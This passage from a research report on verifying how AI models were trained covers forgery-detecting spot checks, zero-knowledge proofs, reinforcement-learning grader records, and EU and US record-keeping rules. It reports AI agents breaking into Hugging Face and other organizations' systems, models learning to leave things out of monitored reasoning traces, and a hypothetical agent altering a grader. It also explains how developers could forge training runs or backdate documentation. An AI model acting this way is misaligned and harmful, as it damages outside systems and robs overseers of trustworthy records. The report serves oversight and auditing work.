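The agreement is fairly close, and most of the excess in the first row was due to chance in which segments were checked. For the image classifier, 22 of the 45 runs with a tenth of the record made up passed. In 21 of them, none of the ten checks landed on a false segment. In the other, a check landed on the segment where training had stopped, but 35 of that segment's 50 steps were genuine, and the tolerance was loose enough to accept it. The segment's error was 0.58, and the tolerance for that model was 0.65 because GPUs did not repeat its calculations exactly. Across the image classifiers, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84.

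None of the statistical methods in the study could distinguish partly made-up runs from honest ones, because the forger had filled the made-up portions with slightly altered measurements from its own genuine training. Outside SciCheck too, an auditor who looks only at a developer's training curves, without repeating any of the computation, could miss a well-made forgery.

The full procedure takes 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as training the model again, since the verifier has to train a complete model for comparison. The spot-check itself took less than 1.5 seconds. The verifier also uses its own run to set the tolerance, but a much shorter run might be enough for that.

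Nguyen and colleagues list several gaps. They did not build the ledger, and they tested only one way of making up a run, which did not include forgeries designed to pass re-execution. If a researcher altered only one segment, the chance of that segment being checked would be 1.5% to 12%. The protocol also doesn't yet require the segments to join into one continuous run that ends at the submitted model, though comparing hashes would fix this. The largest model tested had 500,000 weights, and a trillion-weight model would be two million times larger, so the results support the sampling arithmetic but are little evidence about the practical difficulties of a frontier run.

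### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

All these methods require either showing the weights and data to a verifier or relying on a program running on the developer's machines. A zero-knowledge proof, which mathematically demonstrates that a statement is true without revealing anything else, would require neither. A developer could use one to prove that it had applied the stated training procedure to data with a certain hash, without showing anyone the data.

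*zkDL* (2023) describes its proof as the first such proof for deep learning. According to Liu and Sharma, it takes just under a second per update for a model with 10 million weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes fine-tuning as the natural place to start, because some forms of it change only a small add-on and leave the base model fixed. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) presents a system of this kind, in which the proof fails if the trainer uses a forbidden example, skips or reorders updates, or changes the settings. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a time of about 250 seconds per step for another fine-tuning system, on a model with 13 billion weights. At that rate, proving 656,000 steps one after another would take more than five years, and full training involves far more computation per step.

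These systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed, because they convert the model to whole-number arithmetic, which has no rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that this is acceptable for checking a model's answer but not its training, where the aim is to verify the operations that actually took place.

Their own proposal, from June 2026, would prove only randomly chosen pieces of a run, including the rounding. Before training, the developer would publish a single hash covering its training specification, dataset and starting weights. At each step, its GPUs would hash six sets of intermediate results per layer. A device installed by the auditor would separately hash the traffic between machines. Because the developer wouldn't produce the device's hashes, it could not simply invent a consistent set of hashes for a run that never happened.

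The auditor could then challenge any step and choose random entries from that step's results. The developer would reload the weights, repeat the step and prove that the chosen entries follow from the committed inputs. If an error affects 1% of all the entries, the chance that a sample of 4,605 misses it is 0.99⁴⁶⁰⁵, or about 10⁻²⁰. The auditor would never see the weights, the data or the model's design.

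The proposal includes these estimates for a $100 million run that trains a model of 405 billion weights:

| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Making calculations exactly repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million |
| Hashing intermediate results | $0.5–1.5 million |
| Proving about 10,600 challenges of various sizes | $326,000 |
| Proving one complete training step | $14,000, or 7 hours on 1,024 GPUs |
| Total overhead during training | about 2–10% |

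Some claims would take much less computation to check. Suppose a developer secretly uses α times as much data as it declared, perhaps to stay below a legal limit on computation. Each randomly chosen step then has a 1/α chance of using declared data, so *Q* checks miss the deception with probability α^(−*Q*). Catching it with at least 99% probability would take two checks if the developer used ten times the declared amount, seven if it used twice the amount, and 49 if it used only 10% more.

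Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a deployable proof of concept within about 36 months (mid-2029). They expect the alternative, custom verification chips, to take six to ten years. The evidence so far is a design with a budget, although the paper's title says that such verification "is possible". They measured the overhead of exact repetition on a model of 7 billion weights and estimated much of the rest. For example, their current hashing method adds 1.6% to 3.3% to training time, but the lower figure in the table assumes a faster version.

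They also list thirteen unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation that works out how each weight should change. Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of it for a complete language model in the arithmetic that GPUs use, and the proposed first target is a model of just 1 million weights. If such a proof is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. The present design also doesn't cover training across several data centers, mixture-of-experts models (which send each token to only some of their parts), or reinforcement learning.

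### What reinforcement learning adds

In reinforcement learning, the developer can't commit to all the data in advance, because the model produces much of it during the run. Suppose a model has to fix a bug. It writes a reasoning trace, runs some tests, looks up a web page and submits a solution, which a grader scores. A verifier would need a different kind of record for each part of this episode:

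| Part of the episode | Can a verifier repeat it? | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| The model's text | Yes, if the software is exactly repeatable | The weights in use, the prompt, the random seed and the sampling settings |
| Test results | Usually | The code, the commands and an image of the software environment |
| A web page or a person's rating | No | The answer itself and evidence of where it came from |
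| A score from a program | Yes | The grader's code and its exact input |
| A score from a model | Yes, if the software is exactly repeatable | The grader's weights, instructions, settings and exact input |
| The update to the weights | Yes | The checkpoint with optimizer state, the episodes and their scores |

Rounding causes more trouble here than in pretraining. A tiny difference in one probability can change which word the model samples, and all the text after it may then differ. Once the texts diverge, the verifier can't compare them using a distance tolerance. It could instead feed the recorded text back into the model and check that the seed would have selected each word, allowing for a few mismatches where two words were nearly tied. This would be faster than generating the text again, because a model can process existing text in parallel.

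Tool results and human ratings come from outside the computation, so re-running it can't confirm them. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) shows that such outside answers are a fundamental obstacle for zero-knowledge proofs too. In the standard theoretical model it uses, these proofs can't cover every computation that relies on outside answers, even if both parties may spend far longer on the proof than on the computation. Efficient proofs become possible if the source signs each answer. For example, a search company could sign the pages it returns, and a human rater could sign each rating. If the developer runs the tool itself, however, the signature is the developer's own and doesn't independently confirm the result.

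Grader calls need particular care because a verifier can confirm a weight update without checking the scores behind it. If a verifier had repeated only the weight updates in the affected Anthropic and OpenAI runs, using the recorded scores, every step would have matched. The verifier would have had to examine the exact text given to the graders to discover that it included reasoning traces. *VRMaaS* (2026) concerns a related problem, how to offer a reward model as a service whose results customers can verify.

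None of the re-running protocols described here has been tested on reinforcement learning. Choi and colleagues state that their protocol does not apply to it, because the trainer can't calculate a seed from data that doesn't exist yet. SciCheck's experiments used fixed datasets, and Liu and Sharma's experiments covered ordinary language-model training. The Training Witnesses system accepts any self-contained update program, so it could probably certify that an update used certain episodes and scores. The system would need further records to show that the model wrote those episodes and that the stated grader produced those scores.

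Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues outline an extension that would commit to the seeds, the sampled texts, the reward rules and any reference model used for comparison during training. If the grader is a trained model, its training run would need a verifiable record too. They recommend beginning with mathematics and programming tasks that a simple program can score, which would avoid the need for a second record. A system limited to such tasks would not cover the language-model graders in OpenAI's case or the preference models in Anthropic's.

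## The EU AI Act's documentation and retention duties

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to describe how they trained a model, but lets them decide whether to keep the logs, checkpoints and code that would confirm the description. Once a developer deletes these files, nobody can re-run part of the training run or check what a grader could read.

### What a provider must write down

Article 53 of the EU AI Act, which took effect on 2 August 2025, requires the provider of a general-purpose AI model to draw up technical documentation of the model and keep it up to date. The provider is usually the company that developed the model and put it on the EU market. The documentation must cover the model's training, testing and evaluation results. The provider must supply it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

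The EU AI Act's *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents. Some items concern the product, such as its licence, release date and number of parameters. The items on training are:

- *Method:* the training techniques and the key design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them.
- *Objective:* what the model is "designed to optimise for".
- *Data:* the type and origin of the data, the number of data points, how the provider obtained, selected and filtered them, and how it looked for unsuitable sources and biases.
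- *Computation:* the computing resources used, for example as a number of arithmetic operations, and the training time.
- *Energy:* the known or estimated consumption.

Providers of models with systemic risk, which are the most advanced ones, must add three detailed descriptions. The first covers evaluation strategies and results, including the criteria, metrics and method for identifying limitations. The second covers adversarial testing and model adaptations, "including alignment and fine-tuning". The third explains how the system's software components fit together.

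These duties have two notable limits. Models under a free and open-source licence can be exempt unless they carry systemic risk, so Olmo 3 might not need this documentation, even though its developer published far more than the Annex requires. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model generally documents only its own modification, according to the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025). The full history of a model may therefore be spread across several companies' files.

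### Descriptions and the records behind them

Each item in the Annex could be checked against something that the training run produced:

| Required description | Records that could confirm it |
|---|---|
| Method and reasons for design choices | Plans, approvals, staff messages, code versions |
| What the model is designed to optimize for | Grader code and the exact text each grader received |
| Origin, selection and amount of data | The dataset, filtering code and data order |
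| Computation and training time | Step-by-step metrics and machine logs |
| Evaluation results | Evaluation code and full transcripts |

Annex XI requires only the items in the left-hand column. It doesn't mention checkpoints, training logs, settings files or hashes, and the provider can adjust the level of detail to "the size and risk profile of the model". A provider could comply by writing an accurate document of a few dozen pages, even if it deleted everything in the right-hand column.

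The Act's wording on objectives covers what a model was *designed* to optimize for, which can differ from what happens in the training run. When Anthropic's reward code could read reasoning traces by mistake, a description of the intended design could still have been correct. Someone would have needed the reward code and its inputs to find the error.

A reader can still catch crude falsehoods by comparing the figures with one another. By a common rule of thumb, pretraining takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens should therefore have needed about:

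6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³ = 6 × 10²⁴ operations

If the documentation gives 2 × 10²⁴, at least one of the figures is probably wrong, but a careful forger would make the figures agree. The energy figure doesn't help much either, because a provider that doesn't know its energy consumption may estimate it from the computation figure, and the two will then match even if the computation figure is false.

The Commission can tighten some of this without a new law. Under Article 53 of the EU AI Act, it can adopt delegated acts that set methods for measuring computation and energy, with the aim of "comparable and verifiable documentation". It can also amend Annex XI in light of technological developments. An amendment could, for instance, require the hash of each grader version, though that would be a larger step than refining how providers count operations.

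A further weakness is that a developer can write the account of a run months after the run began, when it already knows how the model turned out. This is possible because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and the Transparency chapter requires the documentation to be complete when the provider places the model on the market. Drug manufacturers, by contrast, must record production steps as they perform them. If the developer abandons a run and never uses it in a released model, it may not have to write any account of it under Annex XI.

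### Three retention periods in a voluntary code

Article 53 and Annex XI don't set a retention period. The periods usually quoted for general-purpose models come from the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* calls the Code a voluntary tool. Providers that sign it can demonstrate compliance with the Act by following it, while others must demonstrate compliance another way.

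In September 2026, the Commission listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta and DeepSeek were not on the list. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter.

Under Measure 1.1 of the Transparency chapter, signatories update the model documentation whenever something relevant changes, but they must keep previous versions until ten years after placing the model on the market. An investigator can therefore see what the company wrote before a problem became public, provided the old versions are genuine.

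In *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the Safety and Security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues sets the other two retention periods. For at least ten years after a model goes on the market, signatories must keep detailed descriptions of its architecture, its integration into larger systems, its evaluations and its safety mitigations (Measure 10.1). They must keep information about serious incidents for at least five years from the date of the document or of the incident, whichever is later (Measure 9.4).

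Article 54 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires a provider established outside the EU to appoint a representative there, who must keep a copy of the Annex XI documentation for ten years after the model's release. This copy could be more useful than one in the developer's own files because the representative may be a separate firm, but it contains the same descriptions and no training logs.

Two other retention rules in the EU AI Act cover high-risk AI systems, such as certain tools for selecting job applicants, rather than training records. Article 18 also sets a ten-year period, for these systems' documentation. Articles 12 and 19 require the systems to log events automatically while they operate, and providers must keep the logs for at least six months. If a company built a hiring tool on a frontier model, the logs could help explain why the tool rejected an applicant, but not how the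 developer had trained the model.

None of the three articles applies yet. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* explains that an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

| Source | What someone must keep | For how long | Who must keep it |
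|---|---|---|---|
| Code, Transparency Measure 1.1 | Earlier versions of the model documentation | Until 10 years after the model's release | Signatories of that chapter |
| Code, Safety and Security Measure 10.1 | Descriptions of architecture, integration, evaluations and mitigations | At least 10 years after release | Signatories of that chapter |
| Code, Safety and Security Measure 9.4 | Information on serious incidents | At least 5 years from the document or incident | Signatories of that chapter |
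| Act, Article 54 | A copy of the Annex XI documentation | 10 years after release | EU representatives of foreign providers |
| Act, Article 18 | Documentation of high-risk systems | 10 years after release | Providers of those systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Act, Article 19 | Operating logs of high-risk systems | At least 6 months | Providers of those systems, from the same dates |

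Keeping a document for ten years is useful to an investigator only if it remains what the developer originally wrote.

### "Unintended alterations"

Measure 1.3 of the Transparency chapter requires signatories to control the documented information for quality and integrity, retain it as evidence of compliance and protect it from "unintended alterations". Regular backups and a folder that only a few people can edit would probably satisfy the last requirement, since they protect against accidental overwriting and software faults that corrupt the only copy. Management could still deliberately rewrite the file, which the phrase "unintended alterations" does not cover.

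Suppose a developer's documentation from March describes a grader that reads the model's reasoning trace. In June, after a journalist asks about it, a manager edits the March version to describe a grader that does not, leaving the date and version number unchanged. This breaks Measure 1.1 because the developer no longer has the original version. But if nobody outside the company ever received the original or its hash, the AI Office would have nothing to compare the edited version with. The AI Office might not see any March version, since under Measure 1.2 signatories answer requests with the most up-to-date information.

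One could argue for a stricter reading of the measure. In computer security, "integrity" normally includes protection from deliberate, unauthorized changes, and a file that its owner can rewrite at will is poor evidence of compliance. The measure also encourages signatories to follow established protocols and technical standards, which could include hashing and timestamping. But signatories have not committed to any particular standard, and a change that management orders is not unauthorized in the usual sense.

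The drafters had reasons to leave this open. Providers must be able to correct and update their documentation, the signatories include small companies as well as Google and Microsoft, and a code that named one technology might soon be out of date. Accidental loss is also probably far more common than forgery. The Commission can already fine providers under the Act for deliberately deceiving it, so the Code doesn't have to include technical measures to prevent this.

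However, fines deter forgery only if someone has a fair chance of detecting it. The cost argument is also weak for model documentation, which might go through only a few dozen versions in ten years. The developer could get an outside timestamp for each finished version, and the manager in the example would then have no March timestamp that matched the edited file.

### Evidence compiled on request

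Besides the four descriptions, Measure 10.1 requires signatories to "keep track of" their processes, measures and key decisions in assessing and reducing systemic risk, and of their reasons for choosing certain methods. They don't have to collect this information in one medium or place, and "may compile it upon the AI Office's request".

Compiling can mean gathering existing documents, such as emails, meeting minutes and issue tracker entries, or writing a new account of what happened. The duty to keep track of the information favors the first meaning, because a company can hardly have kept track of a decision it never recorded. But the measure doesn't specify what counts as keeping track, or require each record to date from the decision. It is also unclear whether the ten-year retention period applies to this additional evidence, because the sentence on retention comes after the list of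 four descriptions but before the evidence.

This lets a dishonest developer write a memo in June to explain a decision made in March, and present it as if it had been written in March. The developer can also leave out genuine documents that contradict its account. The AI Office's request makes both easier, because the developer knows what the investigators want to learn before it assembles the evidence.

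Even so, the flexibility has considerable advantages. A large developer makes thousands of relevant decisions, and the records of them are in the systems its staff use for work. Copying everything into a special archive would be expensive and would put many of the company's secrets in one place, where a thief could find them. The archive might also be worse evidence, because an engineer who objects to a grader in a chat with colleagues will probably write more candidly than a compliance officer preparing a file for the regulator.

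The main weakness is the lack of any rule on when the underlying records must be created. An honest developer could reduce the resulting doubt by supplying the original files with the compiled account and marking which files were added to a witnessed log before the request arrived. The AI Office could then treat the rest as explanations written later, which may well be true but deserve less weight.

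Samwald and colleagues note in an introductory recital that information about the events leading up to an incident may be "lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of the incident. They use this to justify recording relevant information beforehand. The same reasoning applies to a risk decision that nobody questions until a year later, but Measure 10.1 doesn't extend it to such decisions.

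### Copies that the AI Office already holds

The Safety and Security chapter requires signatories to send several documents to the AI Office. Signatories cannot quietly rewrite a document after sending it, and each submission in effect gives the contents an outside timestamp.

The most important document is the Model Report. A signatory must give the AI Office access to it by the time the model goes on the market, with only the redactions that national security laws require. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may submit the full report up to 15 business days later, with an interim report in the meantime. The signatory must update the report when something seriously undermines its justification for accepting the risks. For its most capable models, it must normally update the report at least every six months. Each update needs a version number,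 a date and a list of changes, and must reach the AI Office within five business days of its approval.

The report includes a high-level description of the training method and data, which would pin down a developer's public story about a run as of the release date. It also contains some raw material. For each relevant evaluation, the signatory must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs. Five is a small number. If a model did something alarming in 1% of an evaluation's transcripts, the chance that five random ones would include an example is:

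1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%

Samwald and colleagues let the AI Office ask for a sufficiently large number of further samples. They also require signatories to include any transcript that materially informs the understanding of a risk. But the company draws the samples, and the AI Office cannot tell whether they are random unless it can choose them from a list that the company fixed in advance.

Signatories report incidents to the AI Office on a tighter schedule. Once a signatory learns that its model was involved in an incident, it has two days to send an initial report if the incident seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It then sends further reports at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after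 that. These deadlines leave a company little time to invent a coherent false account, and each later report has to be consistent with the earlier ones.

These deadlines have a limited effect on training records. The final report must include a root cause analysis, which might trace the incident to a fault in training, but the developer writes that analysis itself. If the developer deleted the relevant checkpoints before the incident, the AI Office can't use them to check the analysis.

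### What the Commission can demand

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may request the documentation that the Act requires and "any additional information" necessary to assess the provider's compliance. That could include logs, grader code or old checkpoints. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider may answer through its lawyers but remains responsible for what they send.

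The Commission's power to request a record does not oblige a developer to have kept it. If a developer deleted its checkpoints under an ordinary storage policy before the Commission asked for them, it can truthfully answer that they no longer exist. The Commission would have a stronger case if the developer had deleted something it was required to keep, such as an earlier version of the model documentation.

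Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies only to providers with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can impose a fine for breaking the Act's rules, ignoring a request, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but only if it finds that the provider acted "intentionally or negligently".

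Negligence matters because a company can make a false statement about training in good faith. If a company told the Commission that no reward code could read its model's reasoning traces, and later found an error like Anthropic's, its statement would have been incorrect. Its exposure to a fine would then depend on whether it should have known about the error. It would be in a much better position if it could show that it had tested what the reward code could read before answering. This gives developers some reason of their own to keep good training records.

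The Commission can also inspect a model directly. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows it to demand access to the weights, the source code and the systems that host the model during an evaluation. This can include every level of access that the provider's employees have, and may go further. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. Such access would reveal a lot about the current model, including, for example, whether it hides its reasoning when tested. But the final weights alone would not show evaluators which grader the developer had used earlier in training.

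In evaluations and proceedings over fines, companies must sign digital documents with a qualified electronic signature, the most secure category of signature under EU law, and the Commission sends a dated acknowledgment. A company can't later deny what it submitted or substitute another version. But a valid signature on a backdated memo wouldn't show when an employee wrote it.

The regulation gives the Commission five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. Each investigative step, such as a request for information, restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years in most cases. A fine may therefore still be possible after the Code's five-year retention period for incident records has ended. If a company mishandles an incident in February 2027 and finishes documenting it in June, Measure 9.4 would permit it to delete the records in June 2032. But if the Commission had taken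 investigative steps in 2028 and 2032, it could still impose a fine as late as February 2037. A company might delete the records routinely if it didn't know of the investigation, though it would be reckless to do so if it did.

### The first requests

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties. The Commission spent that year in technical discussions with providers. According to its *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, such discussions remain its first choice after that date, and it reserves the formal powers for cases where discussion is not enough.

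The AI Office used them within weeks. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August under the heading "Simple request for information". Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties to manage those risks.

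In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission asked developers how they protect their models from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they comply with copyright rules. Some had not published the summary of training data that the Act requires. Borak (2026) reports in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

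The copyright questions come closest to covering training records, since a company can't say much about its use of copyrighted works without knowing what was in its data. None of the topics Virkkunen named involved graders, checkpoints or training logs. These priorities are reasonable for a new regulator after a summer of break-ins by AI agents, but they mean that the August requests, as Virkkunen described them, did little to test whether developers could prove how they had trained their models.

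dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had demanded more information from OpenAI and Anthropic after break-ins by their models. OpenAI's agents had attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models had entered the systems of three organizations during tests. Both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before they became public, according to officials in a report carried by Euronext. But the AI Office judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews article.

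*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. A full answer to that last question could well involve training, because graders that read reasoning traces can teach a model to leave things out of those traces. The companies would then need records that let them find their own grading errors.

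The Commission has not announced a formal investigation. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, wrote on 6 December that proceedings could open that month or in January, citing a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies. Lawyers have questioned whether the Act covers the incidents, since they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. The Commission's answer may also matter for training records, because a narrow reading of the Act would exclude more of what happens before release.

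### Who checks the answers

In a November open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarizes, three AI policy organizations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) objected that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. The organizations, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about matters such as computation and evaluation results. Their criticism fits Annex XI well, because if the AI Office had only the required descriptions, it could check that they were complete and consistent but would have to take most of the facts on trust.

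Verification would need people as well as records. The AI Office employs more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the planned staffing inadequate and recommended at least 160 people by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. Forty specialists could examine a few training runs closely each year but could hardly audit every run of every major developer.

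The AI Office has opened a secure channel for people who work with AI providers to report possible violations, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. An employee who saw a manager rewrite the March documentation could report it there. The AI Office would then know which version to ask about, but without an outside copy or hash, it might still have to decide between the employee's account and the company's file.

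## United States rules on keeping and preserving training records

No US federal law specifies which training records AI developers must keep. California and New York have passed laws on frontier developers, but the only retention rule in those laws covers text that developers redact from their published documents. Otherwise, developers can largely decide what to delete until they expect a lawsuit or an investigation.

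### The five-year rule

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This threshold is about 17 times the computation needed to train a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and summarize their risk assessments in a report with each new frontier model.

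A developer may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. If it does, it must describe and justify the redaction as far as it safely can, and "retain the unredacted information for five years". The final version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same rule.

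Suppose a developer reports that its reward code could read the model's reasoning traces in some training episodes, but redacts the percentage as a trade secret. It must keep the percentage for five years, but it may delete the reward code, the episodes and the calculation that produced the figure. If it had left the subject out of the report, it would have had no redacted text to keep.

Neither law requires developers to protect the retained text against later changes, so a manager could replace the percentage with a lower one. The developer could make such a change detectable by hashing the full document with a random number and printing the hash in the redacted version.

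New York's attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. These penalties apply if the developer fails to publish or submit a compliant document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report an incident, or violates its own framework. Failing to retain redacted text is not on this list, though the attorney general might argue that a redacted document complies only if the developer keeps the original.

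The last ground could make voluntary promises about records enforceable. If a large developer commits in its framework to keeping every version of its graders for ten years, deleting one early would violate the framework and expose the company to a penalty. But the law doesn't require that commitment, and the risk of a penalty gives a cautious company some reason not to make it.

Both states also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a developer manages it, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that later discovered an error like Anthropic's could defend its statement more easily if it had kept evidence of its checks, as under the EU's negligence test.

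### The test records that New York dropped

New York's law originally went further. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025, but only after the legislature agreed to change it, as DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* explains. FRB Law's *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law* reports that the December text required developers to keep their unredacted safety protocol and testing records for as long as the model was in use, plus five years. The testing records had to be detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. Developers also had to send copies of the protocol to the attorney general and the state's homeland security division, according to the National Law Review.

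This duty concerned tests of models, so it would not have required developers to keep training logs, checkpoints or graders. But they would have had to keep records such as the test questions, settings and scoring method. An outsider with access to the model could then have repeated an old test and checked the published result.

Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein. They repeal the whole article that the December law had added, including this duty, and replace it with one that has no requirement to keep test records. Summaries of the law written in the winter describe the repealed duty, so it is worth checking a summary's date.

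| | California, SB 53 | New York, December 2025 text | New York, from January 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety documents | Redacted text, 5 years | Full protocol, while the model is in use plus 5 years | Redacted text, 5 years |
| Test records | No duty | Enough detail to repeat the tests, for the same period | No duty |
| Training logs, checkpoints and graders | No duty | No duty | No duty |

For a model released in March 2027 and withdrawn in March 2030, the December text would have required the developer to keep the test records until March 2035. Under the final version, the developer could delete them at once. It would have to keep any redacted text until about March 2032 if the five years run from publication, which the law doesn't specify. The EU's code, by comparison, sets ten-year retention periods for model documentation.

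State officials also lost some access to developers' protocols. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the original law would have let the attorney general read the unredacted protocol. In the final version, a new office in the Department of Financial Services receives developers' reports instead, and no provision expressly entitles it to the unredacted protocol. The office can write rules to implement the law, and may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks or more information after an incident. It could probably use these powers to get more documents, but it is less clear that it could order developers to keep training logs.

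Some of the reports that developers submit will give the states copies that a company can't later rewrite. Every three months, large developers must normally send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Davis Polk, another law firm, notes that developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. It also notes that New York's law lacks California's protections for whistleblowers. An engineer in California who discovered that the company had destroyed redacted text early could report it to the attorney general and be legally protected from retaliation.

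### The White House Accord

The federal government has relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of oversight:

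- Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

None of these commitments, as Mascellino describes them, concerns keeping records. The Accord also creates no regulatory requirements, although Trump called it morally binding.

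Each company has agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The companies have not set a date for the auditors to finish.

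An auditor can't assess controls on training without some evidence of what happened during it, so the Accord may lead developers to keep more records in practice. The minimum standards would be a natural place to specify which ones. Otherwise the auditor will depend on whatever each company has saved, and a company that hires its auditor on 31 December may already have deleted the records of its earlier runs.

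### What prosecutors will ask

On 3 December 2026, the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for prosecutors who evaluate compliance programs at companies that develop, deploy or use AI. Prosecutors consider these programs when deciding whether to charge a company, so a good program can help a company whose employees have broken the law.

*DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did* (Robinson, 2026) describes the Justice Department memorandum in detail. The memorandum directs prosecutors to ask whether a company's records "permit a reliable account" of the instructions, decisions, warnings and actions of the people involved in its use of AI, and of what the AI system did. Sample questions include whether independent staff can reconstruct an agent's actions across several systems, and whether the company can preserve evidence once an investigation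 begins.

The memorandum mentions zero data retention, an arrangement in which an AI provider doesn't store a customer's prompts or the model's answers. Prosecutors are to consider whether a company's choice to use it was reasonable given the risks. For example, a company might have a good privacy reason to use it for medical questions but find it harder to justify for an agent that can move money.

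This does not create a duty to keep records. Smalley (2026), in *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*, quotes the memorandum's statement that it "creates no new legal obligations" and requires no particular "recordkeeping procedure". Weak records are not themselves an offense under the guidance. But a company under investigation for something else may get less credit for its compliance program if it can't explain what its AI systems did. (Falsifying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a separate crime.)

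The questions are mainly about AI in use, but they could also apply to training. If a developer's coding agent changed a grader during a run, a reliable account would have to include what staff told the agent to do, what it changed, and whether anyone noticed a warning. The guidance doesn't require tamper-evident storage, though timestamps from an outside party would make the account more convincing.

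### When a company expects a lawsuit

A company may have to preserve records for litigation even if no other rule requires it to keep them. In US federal courts, this duty begins when a party reasonably anticipates litigation, which may be months before anyone sues. Companies usually respond with a litigation hold, an instruction to staff to stop deleting anything relevant, including through automatic cleanup. The duty covers records that exist when it begins. It doesn't require a company to create better records or recover ones it had already deleted for legitimate reasons.

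Suppose a developer routinely deletes old checkpoints in May, and in July receives a letter threatening a lawsuit over its training data. The May deletion doesn't breach the duty to preserve evidence unless the developer should have expected the dispute by then. Once the letter arrives, though, the developer must preserve any relevant checkpoints it still has, and deleting them in August could lead to sanctions. A witnessed log in which the software recorded each deletion would help establish the dates.

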